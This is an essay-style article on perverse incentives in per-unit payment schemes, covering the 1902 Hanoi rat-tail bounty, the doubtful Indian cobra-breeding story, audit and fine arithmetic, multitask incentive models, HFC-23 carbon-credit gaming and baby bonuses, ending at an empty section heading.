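# Perverse incentives when rewards are paid per unit that recipients can easily produce

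## What is a payment per unit, and how can its recipient produce the units?

A perverse incentive is a reward that works against the purpose of whoever offers it. In many textbook cases, someone offers a fixed sum for each unit that people bring in, such as a dead pest, and those people find a way to supply units without reducing the underlying problem. Economists and business journalists often illustrate this with the rat bounty that the French colonial government of Hanoi paid in 1902.

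### The Hanoi rat bounty

The French had recently built sewers under their own quarter of the city. Brown rats, which came on ships and trains from China, moved into the sewers, and some climbed the outflow pipes and came up through the toilets of French homes. The health officials had good reason to want the rats dead, because bubonic plague was spreading from southern China and medical researchers had recently discovered that rat fleas carry it.

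The American historian Michael Vann found the episode by accident in 1995, when he requested a file in the French colonial archives because he liked its title, "Destruction of Animals in the City". He told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that it held about a hundred identical forms on which officials had recorded, without explanation, the number of rats killed each day in two districts from April to July 1902. The first daily totals were in the hundreds. Totals between 7,000 and 14,000 soon became common, and one day passed 20,000. The numbers then fell to a few thousand, a few dozen and, on the last sheet, zero. The blog Murder Is Everywhere (2017) gives 7,985 rats for the last week of April, 15,041 on 30 May alone and 20,112 on 21 June. Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902* gives 20,114 on 12 June, so one of them appears to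 have miscopied the entry.

Vann filled in the story from memoirs, medical records and other archives in France and Vietnam. The sewer workers went on strike because hunting rats in the sewers was horrible work. The city offered a bounty of about a cent a rat. It asked only for the tail because officials did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall, as Vann explained to Gilbert (2018) in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*. Tails arrived by the thousand. After about three months, people noticed live rats without tails outside Hanoi. Officials investigated and found that villagers in the suburbs were farming rats, and that smugglers were bringing rats and other rodents to the city from all over Tonkin, the northern region of Vietnam.

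Officials recorded the daily totals at the time, but the order of events is much less certain. Three accounts, all based on Vann's work, put the switch to tails at different points. Vann told Franceschini that a bounty on tails brought in hundreds of thousands of rats before the farms were discovered. In Saigoneer's version, based on a talk by Vann, the public bounty on tails came after hired hunters had reached the June peak. Unintended Consequences' *The Cobra Effect Redesigned (Examples & Antidotes)*, which draws on Vann's 2003 article, places the switch after the price had risen from one cent to two in 1902 and to four by 1904. The order matters because, if the hired hunters came first, the 20,000 rats counted at the peak were carcasses from the sewers, and farming played no part in the spike.

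Vann also gives no figures in these interviews for the number of farms, the share of tails that came from them, or Hanoi's rat population before and after the bounty. He told Saigoneer that the French were furious because their money was increasing the number of rats. This is good evidence that officials believed the number was rising, but weaker evidence that it was. The Vietnamese side left few records, so Vann relied partly on police reports and on poems that people recited in public. It seems well established that people produced tails for the bounty, because live rats without tails are hard to explain any other way and officials did find farms. It is plausible that the bounty left Hanoi with more rats than it started with, but nobody counted them.

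### The Delhi cobras

The evidence for the better-known story is much weaker. In the story, British administrators in Delhi offer a bounty for dead cobras, townspeople breed cobras to collect it, the administrators cancel the scheme, and the breeders release their now worthless snakes, leaving Delhi with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert made the tale famous in his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*, and "cobra effect" has since become a common name for any incentive that backfires. The Center for Global Development's *Snakes on a Log Frame* (2014) calls the story "probably apocryphal" and repeats Vann's suggestion that people say "rat effect" instead.

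*How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, published in 2025 by the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue organisation, traces the story of people breeding cobras for bounties through Victorian newspapers and government proceedings. In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a large province in the south, began to pay two annas (threepence) for every venomous snake. It paid for 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873, and over the year it spent £15,728 on more than 1.25 million snakes. In May 1873 the government halved the rate and restricted it to cobras. That September the *Morning Advertiser*, citing a medical journal, mentioned an allegation that some people "used to breed cobras on purpose to get the rewards". The writer doubted it in the same sentence, because Madras had so much snake-filled scrub that nobody needed to breed any.

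The rumour then grew. In 1876 a provincial English newspaper repeated the insinuation that Indians had reared nine-tenths of Bengal's dead cobras in their back yards. By the paper's own count of 82,391 dead cobras, that would be about 74,000 in a year. In 1877 the Government of Bombay declined to raise its rewards because a higher rate would "put a premium on breeding", but it cited no case of breeding. Ten years later it asked some naturalists about the matter. H. M. Phipson of the Bombay Natural History Society replied, in a letter printed in *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* (1887), that breeding for the reward was "highly improbable" because, as far as he knew, cobras had never bred in confinement. Sir Joseph Fayrer, the India Office's senior medical adviser, wrote in 1891 that breeding would never pay, because venomous snakes take so long to grow.

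The Friends of Snakes Society, an advocacy group that wants the term retired, found no contemporary record of a breeding operation and no prosecution. Some of its arguments are weaker than others. There may have been no prosecutions because breeding snakes and killing them broke no rule. The Society also treats Fayrer as a specially credible witness because he favoured bounties, but that gave him a motive to dismiss the standard objection to them. Fayrer's point about slow growth is also weaker than it looks, because Phipson mentions that people could claim the reward on newborn snakes. Phipson's letter is better evidence, since the naturalists had no obvious stake in the answer. It makes cobra farms unlikely, and in any case the rumours came from Madras, Bengal and Bombay, not from Delhi.

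In 1873 Dr Edward Nicholson offered eight annas a cobra at Bangalore, and according to the British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012), villagers were soon bringing him bags of as many as twenty cobras at a time. When he cut the rate to three annas, the supply fell sharply. Nicholson concluded that a low reward would not reduce the cobra population much, while a high one would lead people to search distant places for cobras and keep them alive until there was demand for them. This was a prediction, and he did not report having seen it happen.

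Biology may explain much of the difference between the two stories. A bounty encourages people to breed an animal only where raising it costs less than the bounty pays. Rats reach sexual maturity at about six weeks and live on garbage. According to Unintended Consequences, a cobra lays eggs once a year and takes four to six years to mature.

### Units, goals and cheap units

The *payer* sets and funds the payment, and the *recipient* earns it; economists call them principal and agent. The *unit* is the countable thing that earns the money, which in Hanoi was a rat's tail. The *goal* is what the payer wants and hopes the unit will indicate, which in Hanoi was fewer rats to carry plague. A *cheap unit* earns the payment and costs the recipient little, but does not serve the goal.

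Units that are easy to supply are a problem only if supplying them does nothing for the payer's goal. Phipson thought the breeding rumours had probably started with forest people who picked up snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, in order to claim the reward if the young turned out to be venomous. These hatchlings cost almost nothing to produce and earned the full reward. But they would otherwise have hatched in the wild, so the payer still got what he wanted, and Phipson said the government should encourage the practice.

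Recipients can obtain cheap units in four ways.

- *Manufacturing* means creating more of the problem. The villagers who bred rats outside Hanoi did this.
- *Faking* means forging the evidence. The Center for Global Development describes Somali entrepreneurs who put up empty huts around food-aid camps, because aid agencies estimated the camps' population from the air.
- *Relabelling* means presenting cases that already exist as cases of the kind that earns money. A rodent from the Tonkin countryside posed no danger to the French Quarter, but its tail looked much like any other.
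- *Splitting* means getting several payments out of one case. The palaeontologist G. H. R. von Koenigswald paid people in Java for each fragment of fossil human skull, and later discovered that they had been breaking up whole skulls.

The categories overlap in practice. For example, someone who cuts off a rat's tail and releases the rat has faked a death, and if the rat breeds, they have also helped produce more tails.

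A payment per unit can also fail when recipients don't produce any units the easy way. In 2007 and 2008 the US Army post at Fort Benning, Georgia, paid hunters $40 for each wild pig's tail. Hunters killed 1,138 pigs at a total cost of $57,296, but pig density in the study areas rose by between 23 and 130 per cent. There were rumours that some tails came from butchers. But the researchers who studied the scheme, whose findings Unintended Consequences quotes, attributed the increase to the bait, which fed the pigs, and to hunters' preference for big trophy animals over the ones that mattered most for breeding. If they are right, the problem was the method of hunting, and stricter checks on tails would not have helped, because most of the tails could have been genuine.

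### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and fraud

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both apply to payments for rat tails, but they are much broader, since neither requires that anyone receive money, let alone money for each item. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control. Most people know the later and looser wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it should monitor.

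Paying by the unit removes any natural place to stop. A school that has to reach a certain pass rate can relax once it gets there, whereas the ten-thousandth rat tail earns as much as the first. Nicholson warned at Bangalore that under a high reward "the expenditure would be unlimited". The count can also stay accurate, unlike the indicators Goodhart and Campbell describe, which become unreliable. If a farmer breeds a rat, kills it and hands in the tail, the city's tally of dead rats is still correct, but it no longer has anything to do with the rats in the sewers.

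For the same reason, the subject is wider than fraud. Faking units is fraud, and recipients are not the only people who do it. Fayrer documented officials in earlier Indian wildlife schemes who falsified bounty records. Manufacturing units, by contrast, can be legal and involve no false claims. In 2022 some Americans 3D-printed crude parts that just met the legal definition of a firearm and took them to gun buyback events, where the authorities pay a flat rate for each gun. An officer could have examined every part and found nothing false. An *audit*, a check on whether a claimed unit is genuine, therefore catches manufacturing only if the rules cover where the unit came from and the auditor can find that out, which is not possible from a rat's tail alone.

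### Why payers count units anyway

People usually pay by the unit because the goal itself is hard to observe. Officials in Hanoi could not count the rats in the sewers, let alone the plague cases that the campaign had prevented, but anyone could count tails at a desk. A fixed price also looks fair, since everybody gets the same amount for the same thing, and the payer doesn't have to supervise people in a place where no supervisor wants to go.

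The death records from Madras show how unreliable the alternative could be. According to the British Library, recorded deaths from snakebite there rose from 1,033 in 1871/72 to 2,094 in 1872/73, the year the government bought more than a million snakes. This rise is weak evidence that the bounty made things worse. Fayrer called the death returns "very imperfect", and officials who have just started to worry about snakebite will probably record more of it. The government therefore could not tell whether fewer people were dying, although it knew exactly what it had spent on snakes.

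Making units easier to count can also make the count less reliable. The city accepted rats' tails because carcasses were a nuisance, although a tail is much weaker evidence that a rat is dead. Stricter requirements can discourage people from taking part. In a Bengal trial of 1874, people in the Howrah district had to catch cobras alive and carry them for several hours to a government station, for about what they earned from a day's ordinary work. Most divisions of Bengal reported no cobras at all. The rule on live snakes was only part of the reason, since the season was wrong and the pay was poor.

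The Center for Global Development recommends tying payment more closely to the goal, for instance by rewarding local administrators for a fall in snakebite deaths and letting them decide how to achieve it. Breeding cobras would then earn nothing. The advice is sensible where someone independent can count the deaths. If the count came from returns like those of Madras, an administrator could earn the same reward by recording fewer deaths.

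## When does producing cheap units pay better than doing the work?

Someone who can supply either genuine units or easily produced ones will compare what an hour of each earns. The comparison depends on the payment, the time each kind of unit takes, the chance of getting caught and the punishment.

### Payment, audit and fine

Suppose the payer gives b for each unit it accepts. It also runs audits, which catch a cheap unit with probability q. A recipient who gets caught loses the payment for that unit and pays a fine F on top. On average, then, a cheap unit earns

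(1 − q)b − qF

less whatever it cost to produce. A genuine unit earns b, less its own cost, as long as the auditors never reject one by mistake.

Suppose that producing a unit takes only time: two hours for a genuine unit and half an hour for a cheap one. With no audit, an hour of honest work earns b/2 and an hour of producing cheap units earns 2b. Cheap units pay four times as much per hour at every value of b, so the payer can't fix this by raising the payment.

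Raising the reward per unit, b, can make the problem worse by attracting newcomers. Someone who can earn $10 an hour elsewhere will start making cheap units once b passes $5. She would not do honest work for the reward until b passed $20, and by then she could earn $40 an hour from cheap units.

Audits make cheap units less profitable. If the payer catches a share q of them and withholds payment but charges no fine, an hour of cheap units earns 2(1 − q)b. This falls to b/2, the hourly earnings of an honest worker, only when q reaches 75 per cent. If the payer also charges a fine of three times the payment for each unit caught, an hour of cheap units earns 2b(1 − 4q), and the break-even point drops to 18.75 per cent.

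In general, if a cheap unit takes time c and a genuine one takes time g, the two pay equally well when

q = (1 − c/g) / (1 + F/b).

The table gives this break-even rate for a genuine unit that takes two hours.

| Fine | Cheap unit takes 30 minutes | Cheap unit takes 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 99.2% |
| Equal to the payment | 37.5% | 49.6% |
| Three times the payment | 18.75% | 24.8% |
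| Nine times the payment | 7.5% | 9.9% |

Without a fine, a payer facing one-minute units has to catch practically all of them. With a fine of three times the payment, the payer never has to catch more than a quarter, even if cheap units take no time to produce. The fine's effect depends on its size relative to the payment. If the law sets the fine at $30, the payer has to catch 18.75 per cent of cheap units when the payment is $10, but 37.5 per cent when it is $30. So raising the payment without raising the fine makes cheating more attractive.

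Auditing rarely and fining heavily may drive away honest people, because auditors make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly reject one genuine unit in twenty. A fine of three times the payment then cuts an honest worker's average earnings from b to 0.8b per unit, and a fine of nine times the payment cuts them to 0.5b. Many recipients also couldn't pay a large fine, so the threat of one would do little to deter them.

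The bigger difficulty is that q measures how often auditors recognise a cheap unit, not how often they inspect one. Inspecting more of Hanoi's farmed tails would have left q at zero, so a fine would have had no effect.

The arithmetic also implies that recipients switch completely from one kind of unit to the other, because it assumes that every hour is alike and that people care only about money. In practice, some people won't cheat, and the supply of cheap units may run out. If a recipient can find only ten cheap units a week, she spends five hours on them and the rest of her time on honest work. The payer then gets what it wanted at an inflated price, which is a much milder failure than getting nothing.

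### What happens when the payment stops

Breeding animals for their tails, unlike faking the tails, leaves live animals behind when the payments end. A farmer who wants to hand in tails every month has to keep a breeding stock, which the payer never sees.

If hunters kill 300 wild rats while farmers outside the city build up a stock of 500, there are 200 more rats than at the start, although fewer are in the sewers. When the city cancels the bounty, the farmers' rats become worthless, and releasing them is less trouble than killing them. The released rats more than replace the 300 that the hunters killed, leaving the city with more rats than it had before the bounty.

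This makes a payment for manufactured units hard to withdraw. The city could offer to buy the remaining rats, but farmers who expected this would breed more. It may work better to give notice shorter than the time it takes to raise a rat, so that farmers can collect payment for the rats they have but can't profitably raise new ones. If forged tails are the only problem, the city can stop paying at once.

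The logic of the cobra story applies wherever recipients control something harmful and the payment gives them a reason to contain it. Factories that could let a greenhouse gas escape, discussed below, are another example.

### When the payer can measure only part of the work

So far, one of the recipient's choices has been worthless to the payer. In most jobs, though, nearly everything a person might do has some value, and the payer can measure only some of what they do. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out how strongly a payer should reward the measurable part in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In one of their examples, a teacher can spend time on basic skills, which standardised tests measure, or on curiosity and higher-order thinking, which the tests don't.

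In their model the recipient puts effort t₁ into the measured task and t₂ into the other, at a personal cost C that rises more and more steeply. The payer sees a score equal to t₁ plus random error, and pays a fixed wage plus an amount α for each point. The recipient dislikes risk and the payer is indifferent to it. If some effort goes into both tasks, the best rate per point is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

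B₁ and B₂ are how much a little more effort on each task is worth to the payer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how fast each task becomes more burdensome as the recipient does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much more burdensome one task becomes when the recipient puts more effort into the other. The recipient's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of random error in the score.

The denominator reflects an older idea in economics, that a noisy score makes pay risky, so the payer should attach less money to it. The subtraction in the numerator accounts for the second task. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and paying for higher test scores reduces the teaching that the test misses. Suppose the tasks are equally valuable, C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, and the score has no error. The best rate is then half of what it would be if teaching basic skills were the teacher's only task.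 If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the payer should pay more per point than the measured task is worth on its own.

In a model by Holmstrom and Milgrom, a building contractor is equally willing to spend his hours on finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, or on care and attention to detail, which she can't. A job done without any care is worth nothing to her. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads him to put all his effort into punctuality, so the best contract is a flat fee with no bonus, even if he doesn't mind risk.

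Paying a fixed wage works only if the contractor is willing to do a fair amount of work for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that he is, because people take some pleasure in working up to a point. That assumption is reasonable for a teacher or a builder, but much less so for a stranger who brings animal tails to an office to collect a bounty, and who would probably do very little for a flat wage. The advice to pay a fixed wage therefore suits employers better than it suits governments that offer bounties.

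Their paper discusses outright cheating only briefly. They mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her students to improve her own rating, and in a footnote they consider recipients who manipulate the measure. If the manipulation wastes resources, they write, the payer should weigh that waste against the genuine work the incentive produces. They add that, for a suitably chosen cost of manipulation, the best rate is exactly the same as with random error. A payer who expects some cheating may therefore have the same reason to pay less per unit as one with a noisy score.

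Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, reached a related result that doesn't depend on either side disliking risk. In his model, the payer can't base the payment on its own objective and has to use some other measure, while the recipient can see when effort will raise that measure and when it won't. Such contracts generally fall short of the best possible outcome, by an amount that depends on how the measure relates to the payer's objective.

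A stripped-down version makes this relationship precise. Let P be the amount that a little more effort adds to the measure, and V the amount it adds to the goal. Both vary from day to day, and only the recipient knows today's values. If the cost of effort is half its square, the recipient works until effort equals the payment rate times P, and the payer's best rate is

E[V × P] / E[P²],

where E means the average over all days. Suppose that on half of the days effort adds 1 to the measure and 1 to the goal. On the other half there is a chance to make cheap units, and effort adds 4 to the measure and nothing to the goal, the same four-to-one advantage as in the example with hours. The best rate is then one-seventeenth of what it would be if every day were of the first kind. Even at this rate, the arrangement produces only one-seventeenth of the net benefit that the payer and recipient could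 have had if the payer had been able to reward the goal directly.

The model provides one explanation for Goodhart's law. Whether a reward works depends on whether the actions recipients can take to raise the measure also advance the goal, and a payer often learns what those actions are only after it starts paying.

In a survey of the field, Prendergast (1999) grouped both papers under the name "multi-tasking" and drew from them the prediction that employers should avoid explicit pay for performance in complex jobs, where people have plenty of scope to shift their effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom had already given the example of fast-food chains such as McDonald's, where franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. According to the theory, companies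 withheld such incentives so that managers wouldn't neglect the restaurant's long-term value. But economists already knew about this pattern, so explaining it is a weak test of the theory.

### Credits for destroying HFC-23

The chemical industry offers a better test, where factories had to report what they produced and payments started and stopped under the rules. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a United Nations scheme under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, gave projects in developing countries one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that they kept out of the atmosphere. Governments and companies in industrialised countries bought the credits to cover their own emissions.

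Nineteen of the projects were at factories that made HCFC-22, a refrigerant. The process also produces a waste gas called HFC-23, which factories in developing countries had released into the air. HFC-23 is such a powerful greenhouse gas that the scheme counted one tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory that burned one tonne received 11,700 credits. According to *Let's stop people scamming billions from the carbon market* (Walravens, 2010), destroying the gas cost as little as $0.20 per credit, while credits sold for about $16 on average between 2005 and 2008. At those prices, a factory could spend $2,340 on burning a tonne of HFC-23 and sell the credits for about $187,000.

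Here the unit is a credit, the goal is less greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, and a cheap unit is a credit for destroying gas that the factory would not have made without the payment. This is a pure case of manufacturing. The incinerator really destroyed the gas, so an inspector who checked the meters would find nothing wrong. The harm comes later, when the buyer of the credit emits a tonne of carbon dioxide that the credit was supposed to cancel out.

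A factory could make more HFC-23 by producing more refrigerant, or by running the process so that each tonne of refrigerant came with more waste. Both methods cost money. The CDM Methodologies Panel, the technical body that advised the scheme's board, noted that a high waste ratio loses fluorine, which gives operators a reason to keep it low. But the lost fluorine was worth little compared with the credits. Schneider and Graichen had already warned in 2004 that even at $3 a credit, the scheme would cut the cost of making the refrigerant by about 60 per cent.

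The scheme's designers knew about the danger and limited the credits a factory could earn. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) describes how the limits changed. The first two versions of the rules limited the creditable waste ratio to at most 4 per cent, but set no fixed limit on the amount of refrigerant. The next three versions, which covered most of the projects, gave each factory a fixed annual limit. This was the largest amount of refrigerant it had made in a year before the scheme began, multiplied by its lowest past waste ratio or 3 per cent, whichever was lower. Factories without at least three years of operation in the early 2000s could not take part, so nobody could build a new factory to earn credits.

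These rules created a natural experiment, because a factory that reached its refrigerant limit before the end of its crediting year earned no more credits until the next year began, however much waste it burned. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, compared these periods with the rest using data from the registered projects. He found that the factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. He also concluded that the scheme's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they made.

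In a request to revise the rules, CDM Watch (2010), a group that monitored the scheme, reported that two factories ran at much lower waste ratios when no credits were available. One was at Changshu in China. *Ethically Bankrupt* (Environmental Investigation Agency, 2010) reports that this factory's ratio averaged 1.1 per cent from December 2008 to April 2009, when it could not earn credits but was making a normal amount of refrigerant. In the rest of the year the ratio was so much higher that the factory received about twice as many credits as it would have at 1.1 per cent. A lasting technical improvement wouldn't explain this, because the ratio was low only when the credits had run out.

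Another Chinese factory made a steady 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its limit. It then cut production, shut down in April 2008, and restarted on 1 May, the first day of the new crediting year.

The Environmental Investigation Agency is a campaigning organisation, and its report often uses words such as "scandal" and "fake". But the figures come from reports that the factories themselves filed, and Schneider's article in an academic journal supports the same conclusion. The comparison is limited because few factories had credit-free periods. The evidence that payment changed the waste ratio within a single factory comes mainly from two of them.

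### A limit that becomes a target

The cap's effect shows in the data from many more factories. *Ethically Bankrupt* reports that thirteen projects kept their waste ratio at or slightly above the highest level that earned credits, whereas most factories' ratios had varied much more before the credits began. The Methodologies Panel also found that twelve factories stopped making refrigerant when they reached their limit, and that only two made less than their limit.

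According to its planning document, one factory whose credits the World Bank had contracted to buy would destroy more gas than it could claim for, because its waste ratio had been above its cap of 2.88 per cent in each of the previous three years. After the factory joined the scheme, the ratio fell to 2.90 per cent in 2007 and 2.89 per cent from 2008 to 2010. The factory reduced its waste, but stopped almost exactly where reducing it further would have meant fewer credits.

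This follows from the arithmetic if the payer pays b for each unit up to a limit and nothing beyond it. Above the limit, extra waste earns no money and still uses up fluorine, so a well-run factory avoids producing it. Below the limit, the factory loses a large payment for every tonne of waste it avoids. The cap prevented unlimited production of waste, but it also gave each operator an exact production target.

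The scheme's board investigated in the summer of 2010. It blocked new credits for six factories and asked for ten years of data from five in China, according to Inside Climate News' *World Bank Caught in Controversy Over Suspect Carbon Credits* (2010). Companies in China and India denied that they had manipulated production data. The campaigners replied that this was beside the point, since accurate data showed that production followed the credits. Pedro Martins Barata, the board's vice-chairman, accepted that there was a problem, but in Scientific American's *U.N. Body Probes Cases of Paying Greenhouse Gas Emitters* he distinguished between gaming the system and "exploiting a flaw in the methodology". The distinction matters legally, but it made little difference to the atmosphere. Better audits would not have solved the problem, because companies could exploit the flaw while reporting accurate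 data.

### The World Bank's defence

The World Bank was the projects' most prominent defender. Its arguments deserve an answer even though it had a direct interest in the outcome, having contracted in 2006 to buy almost 130 million credits from two of the Chinese factories for €775 million.

The Bank called its critics' analysis "narrow and simplistic" because it ignored the factories' operating conditions and technical capacity, according to Eco-Business' *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants*. On this view, factories that stopped near the limit may have been unable to produce more. That could be true of some, and the critics could not rule it out factory by factory. But it can't explain why one factory shut in April and reopened on the first day it could earn credits again.

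The Bank also said that income from the credits did not exceed income from the refrigerant itself. The campaigners calculated that at €8 a credit, a tonne of refrigerant brought in about €2,695 in credits, compared with a record market price of €1,626. But China taxed the credits at 65 per cent, which left its factories about €943, so the Bank's claim holds for a Chinese factory if one compares income after this tax. However, raw materials for the refrigerant cost about €1,026 a tonne, which left €600 from the refrigerant, less than the factory earned from the credits. Comparing totals also does not show whether a factory had an incentive to produce more waste, because it could make most of its money from refrigerant and still profit from each additional tonne of waste.

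The World Bank's best argument was that the credits were the only money available to developing countries for destroying HFC-23. *World Bank Defends Controversial HFC Carbon-Cut Plants* (Szabo, 2010) quotes a statement in which the Bank said this and advised against suspending the rules until something replaced them. Destroying too much gas under a wasteful scheme could be better for the climate than releasing all of it.

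Munnings and colleagues later examined whether twelve of the projects, eleven in China and one in Mexico, did more harm than good from 2006 to 2013. Factories earned some credits for destroying gas that they wouldn't have produced without the scheme. But because of the fixed cap, they also destroyed some gas without earning credits, which was a real benefit if their waste would otherwise have grown. In the scenario the researchers considered most plausible, the factories received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they shouldn't have, and no credit for 5,941 tonnes that they really did prevent, so the two nearly cancelled out.

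Their estimates range from 147 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide equivalent to a reduction of 555 million tonnes. The 555 million figure assumes an ideal scheme in which nobody responded to perverse incentives. With those incentives included, the largest reduction is 503 million tonnes. The middle estimate also depends on a growth rate that a single expert suggested to the researchers, and the estimates come from a discussion paper that may not have been peer reviewed.

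Much of the disagreement stems from different assumptions about how much waste the factories would have produced without the credits. In the middle scenario, about 14 per cent of the credits were unjustified, while the Environmental Investigation Agency put the share at between half and two-thirds. The agency assumed that factories could have reached the best available waste ratio, between 1 and 1.4 per cent. Munnings and colleagues started from actual emissions in 2002, before the factories knew about the scheme, when the ratio averaged 3.2 per cent. It is well established that the credits changed how some factories operated, but whether the projects as a whole harmed the climate is still an open question.

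### What happened when the cap moved

Russia is the clearest example of what factories do without a cap. It took part in Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's parallel scheme for industrialised countries, which let host governments approve projects and issue credits themselves. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, reports that three of four Russian projects lost their safeguards and the fourth never had any. Some of the projects destroyed HFC-23 and others sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another very powerful greenhouse gas, which also escapes as waste when factories make it for electrical equipment.

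Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied what followed, and Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* summarises their findings. Waste at the plants, in Perm and the Kirov region, rose to record levels. At the Perm plant, wasted SF6 had been 2 per cent of useful output, but between 2008 and 2010 it was 16.9 per cent. Useful output did not rise to match, so higher demand can't explain the increase. Schneider estimated that the plants received between 28 and 33 million extra credits. Yeo gives the projects' total as 54 million, so by his estimate more than half of their credits were for gas they made because of the credits.

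The Chinese factories kept close to their caps, while waste at the Russian plants multiplied once nothing limited it. The Russian government also had little reason to be strict. The collapse of Soviet industry had already made its Kyoto target easy to meet, so it lost nothing by giving away credits for reductions that had not happened. Calel had argued in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's earlier article, that the underlying fault in these schemes was institutional, not just a poor choice of baseline. The Russian case supports this argument, since a cap is of little use if the people who enforce it don't care whether plants exceed it.

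The CDM, meanwhile, tightened its cap. The board suspended the HFC-23 rules in 2010, and CDM Watch (2011) reports that the CDM Methodologies Panel proposed a lower cap the following year. The panel's *Approaches for AM0001* discusses a creditable waste ratio of 1 per cent, or a higher one, such as 1.2 per cent, for factories that also burned the gas from production lines outside the scheme. The sixth version of the rules adopted 1 per cent, so a tonne of refrigerant could earn at most 117 credits, down from 351 under the old maximum of 3 per cent.

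This change was sensible because it removed most of the reward for extra waste but still left a reason to burn the gas. A factory with a ratio of 2.9 per cent would have to destroy nearly three times as much gas as it received credits for. At the campaigners' figure of €0.17 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, this would cost about €58 per tonne of refrigerant, which 117 credits would cover if they sold for more than about €0.50 each. A Chinese factory that paid the 65 per cent tax would need a price of about €1.40.

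It was hard to tell how the new cap affected factories' behaviour because the largest market for the credits closed at about the same time. The European Union stopped companies in its emissions trading system from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013, and New Zealand had introduced a similar ban a few months earlier. Running the incinerators had been highly profitable but now cost the factories money, and no other payment had fully replaced the credits. Munnings and colleagues warned that if the factories left the scheme when their crediting periods ran out, they could release HFC-23 equivalent to about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

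## Do welfare payments per person or per case create more cases?

The factories that burned HFC-23 could make more of this waste gas cheaply, and some did when each tonne earned credits. If the same reasoning applies to public spending, a payment should produce few extra cases when each case is a heavy burden on the recipient, and many when a case requires only a date, a diagnosis or a certificate. Payments per child are a good place to start because few units require as much from the recipient as a child.

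### Payments per child

Governments pay per child for two reasons. Baby bonuses are meant to increase births. Higher welfare payments for larger families are meant to support children who already exist, and critics call them perverse if they lead poor parents to have more children. In both cases, the question is how much births respond to money.

Quebec's Allowance for Newborn Children, which ran from May 1988 to September 1997, paid C$500 for a first child. For a third or later child it paid C$3,000 at first and C$8,000 from 1992, in instalments over five years. Milligan (2002), in *Subsidizing the Stork*, calculated that the allowance covered 1.3 per cent of the direct cost of a first child's first five years and 30.1 per cent of a third child's.

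Milligan used the 1991 and 1996 Canadian censuses to compare how the share of women under 35 who had a child under six changed in Quebec and in the rest of Canada. He also checked whether Quebec's increase was larger among families who qualified for larger payments. After adjusting for education, income and other differences, he estimated that the allowance raised the chance of having a child by 12 per cent on average. The increase was 9.8 per cent for first children, 13.1 for second children and 24.7 for third and later children.

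A general change in attitudes to family life wouldn't easily produce that pattern. The rate of third and later births also fell by 18 per cent between 1996 and 2000, after Quebec cancelled the allowance, although the province expanded subsidised daycare at the same time. The figure for first children is harder to believe, because C$500 is a tiny part of what a child costs. Milligan suggests that couples having their first child may have had the larger payments for later ones in mind. But something else may have raised births in Quebec. If it explains the whole increase in first births, the effect on third births falls to about 14 per cent. Without adjustments, the average increase is only 5.6 per cent.

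Most of the money went to parents who would have had the child anyway. In general, if a government pays b for every birth and births rise by a proportion r, each extra birth costs it

b(1 + r) / r.

If payments raise births by 10 per cent, the government pays for eleven babies for each additional one. Quebec's payments varied, and Milligan (2002) estimated in *Quebec's Baby Bonus* that they cost more than C$15,000 per additional child, almost twice the largest payment.

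Australia introduced a flat bonus of A$3,000 per baby in July 2004. According to the e61 Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, the bonus raised births by 6.5 per cent, or about 16,250 babies in the first year. By the formula, each additional baby cost about A$49,000 in bonuses. Mothers exposed to the policy had 6.8 per cent more children by 2022, so they weren't just having the same number of children earlier.

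Other estimates for Australia differ widely. Fertility there rose from 1.73 to 1.96 children per woman between 2001 and 2008, but *The contribution of increases in family benefits to Australia's early 21st-century fertility*, which followed individual women through a long-running survey, found that the bonus had only a slight effect. Drago et al. (2011) put the cost at more than A$100,000 per extra birth, which would imply a rise of about 3 per cent. By contrast, *Reversing fertility decline in Japan with foreign pro-natalist policies, 1990–2035*, a review of policies that Japan might copy, attributes a 12.8 per cent increase to the bonus.

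The newest evidence comes from Flint, Michigan, which in 2024 began to pay families $7,500 per baby under a programme called Rx Kids. Hartley and Jaros (2026), in *Do Baby Bonuses Increase Fertility?*, report that births that year were about 7.5 per cent above the average of the previous three years, at a cost of $107,000 per extra birth. They also compared places that joined the programme at different times, and allowed for women moving in from neighbouring towns. But women who gave birth in the first eight months of 2024 were already pregnant when the year began, so the bonus can explain their pregnancies only if they had heard about it before they conceived.

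### Cutting payments for larger families

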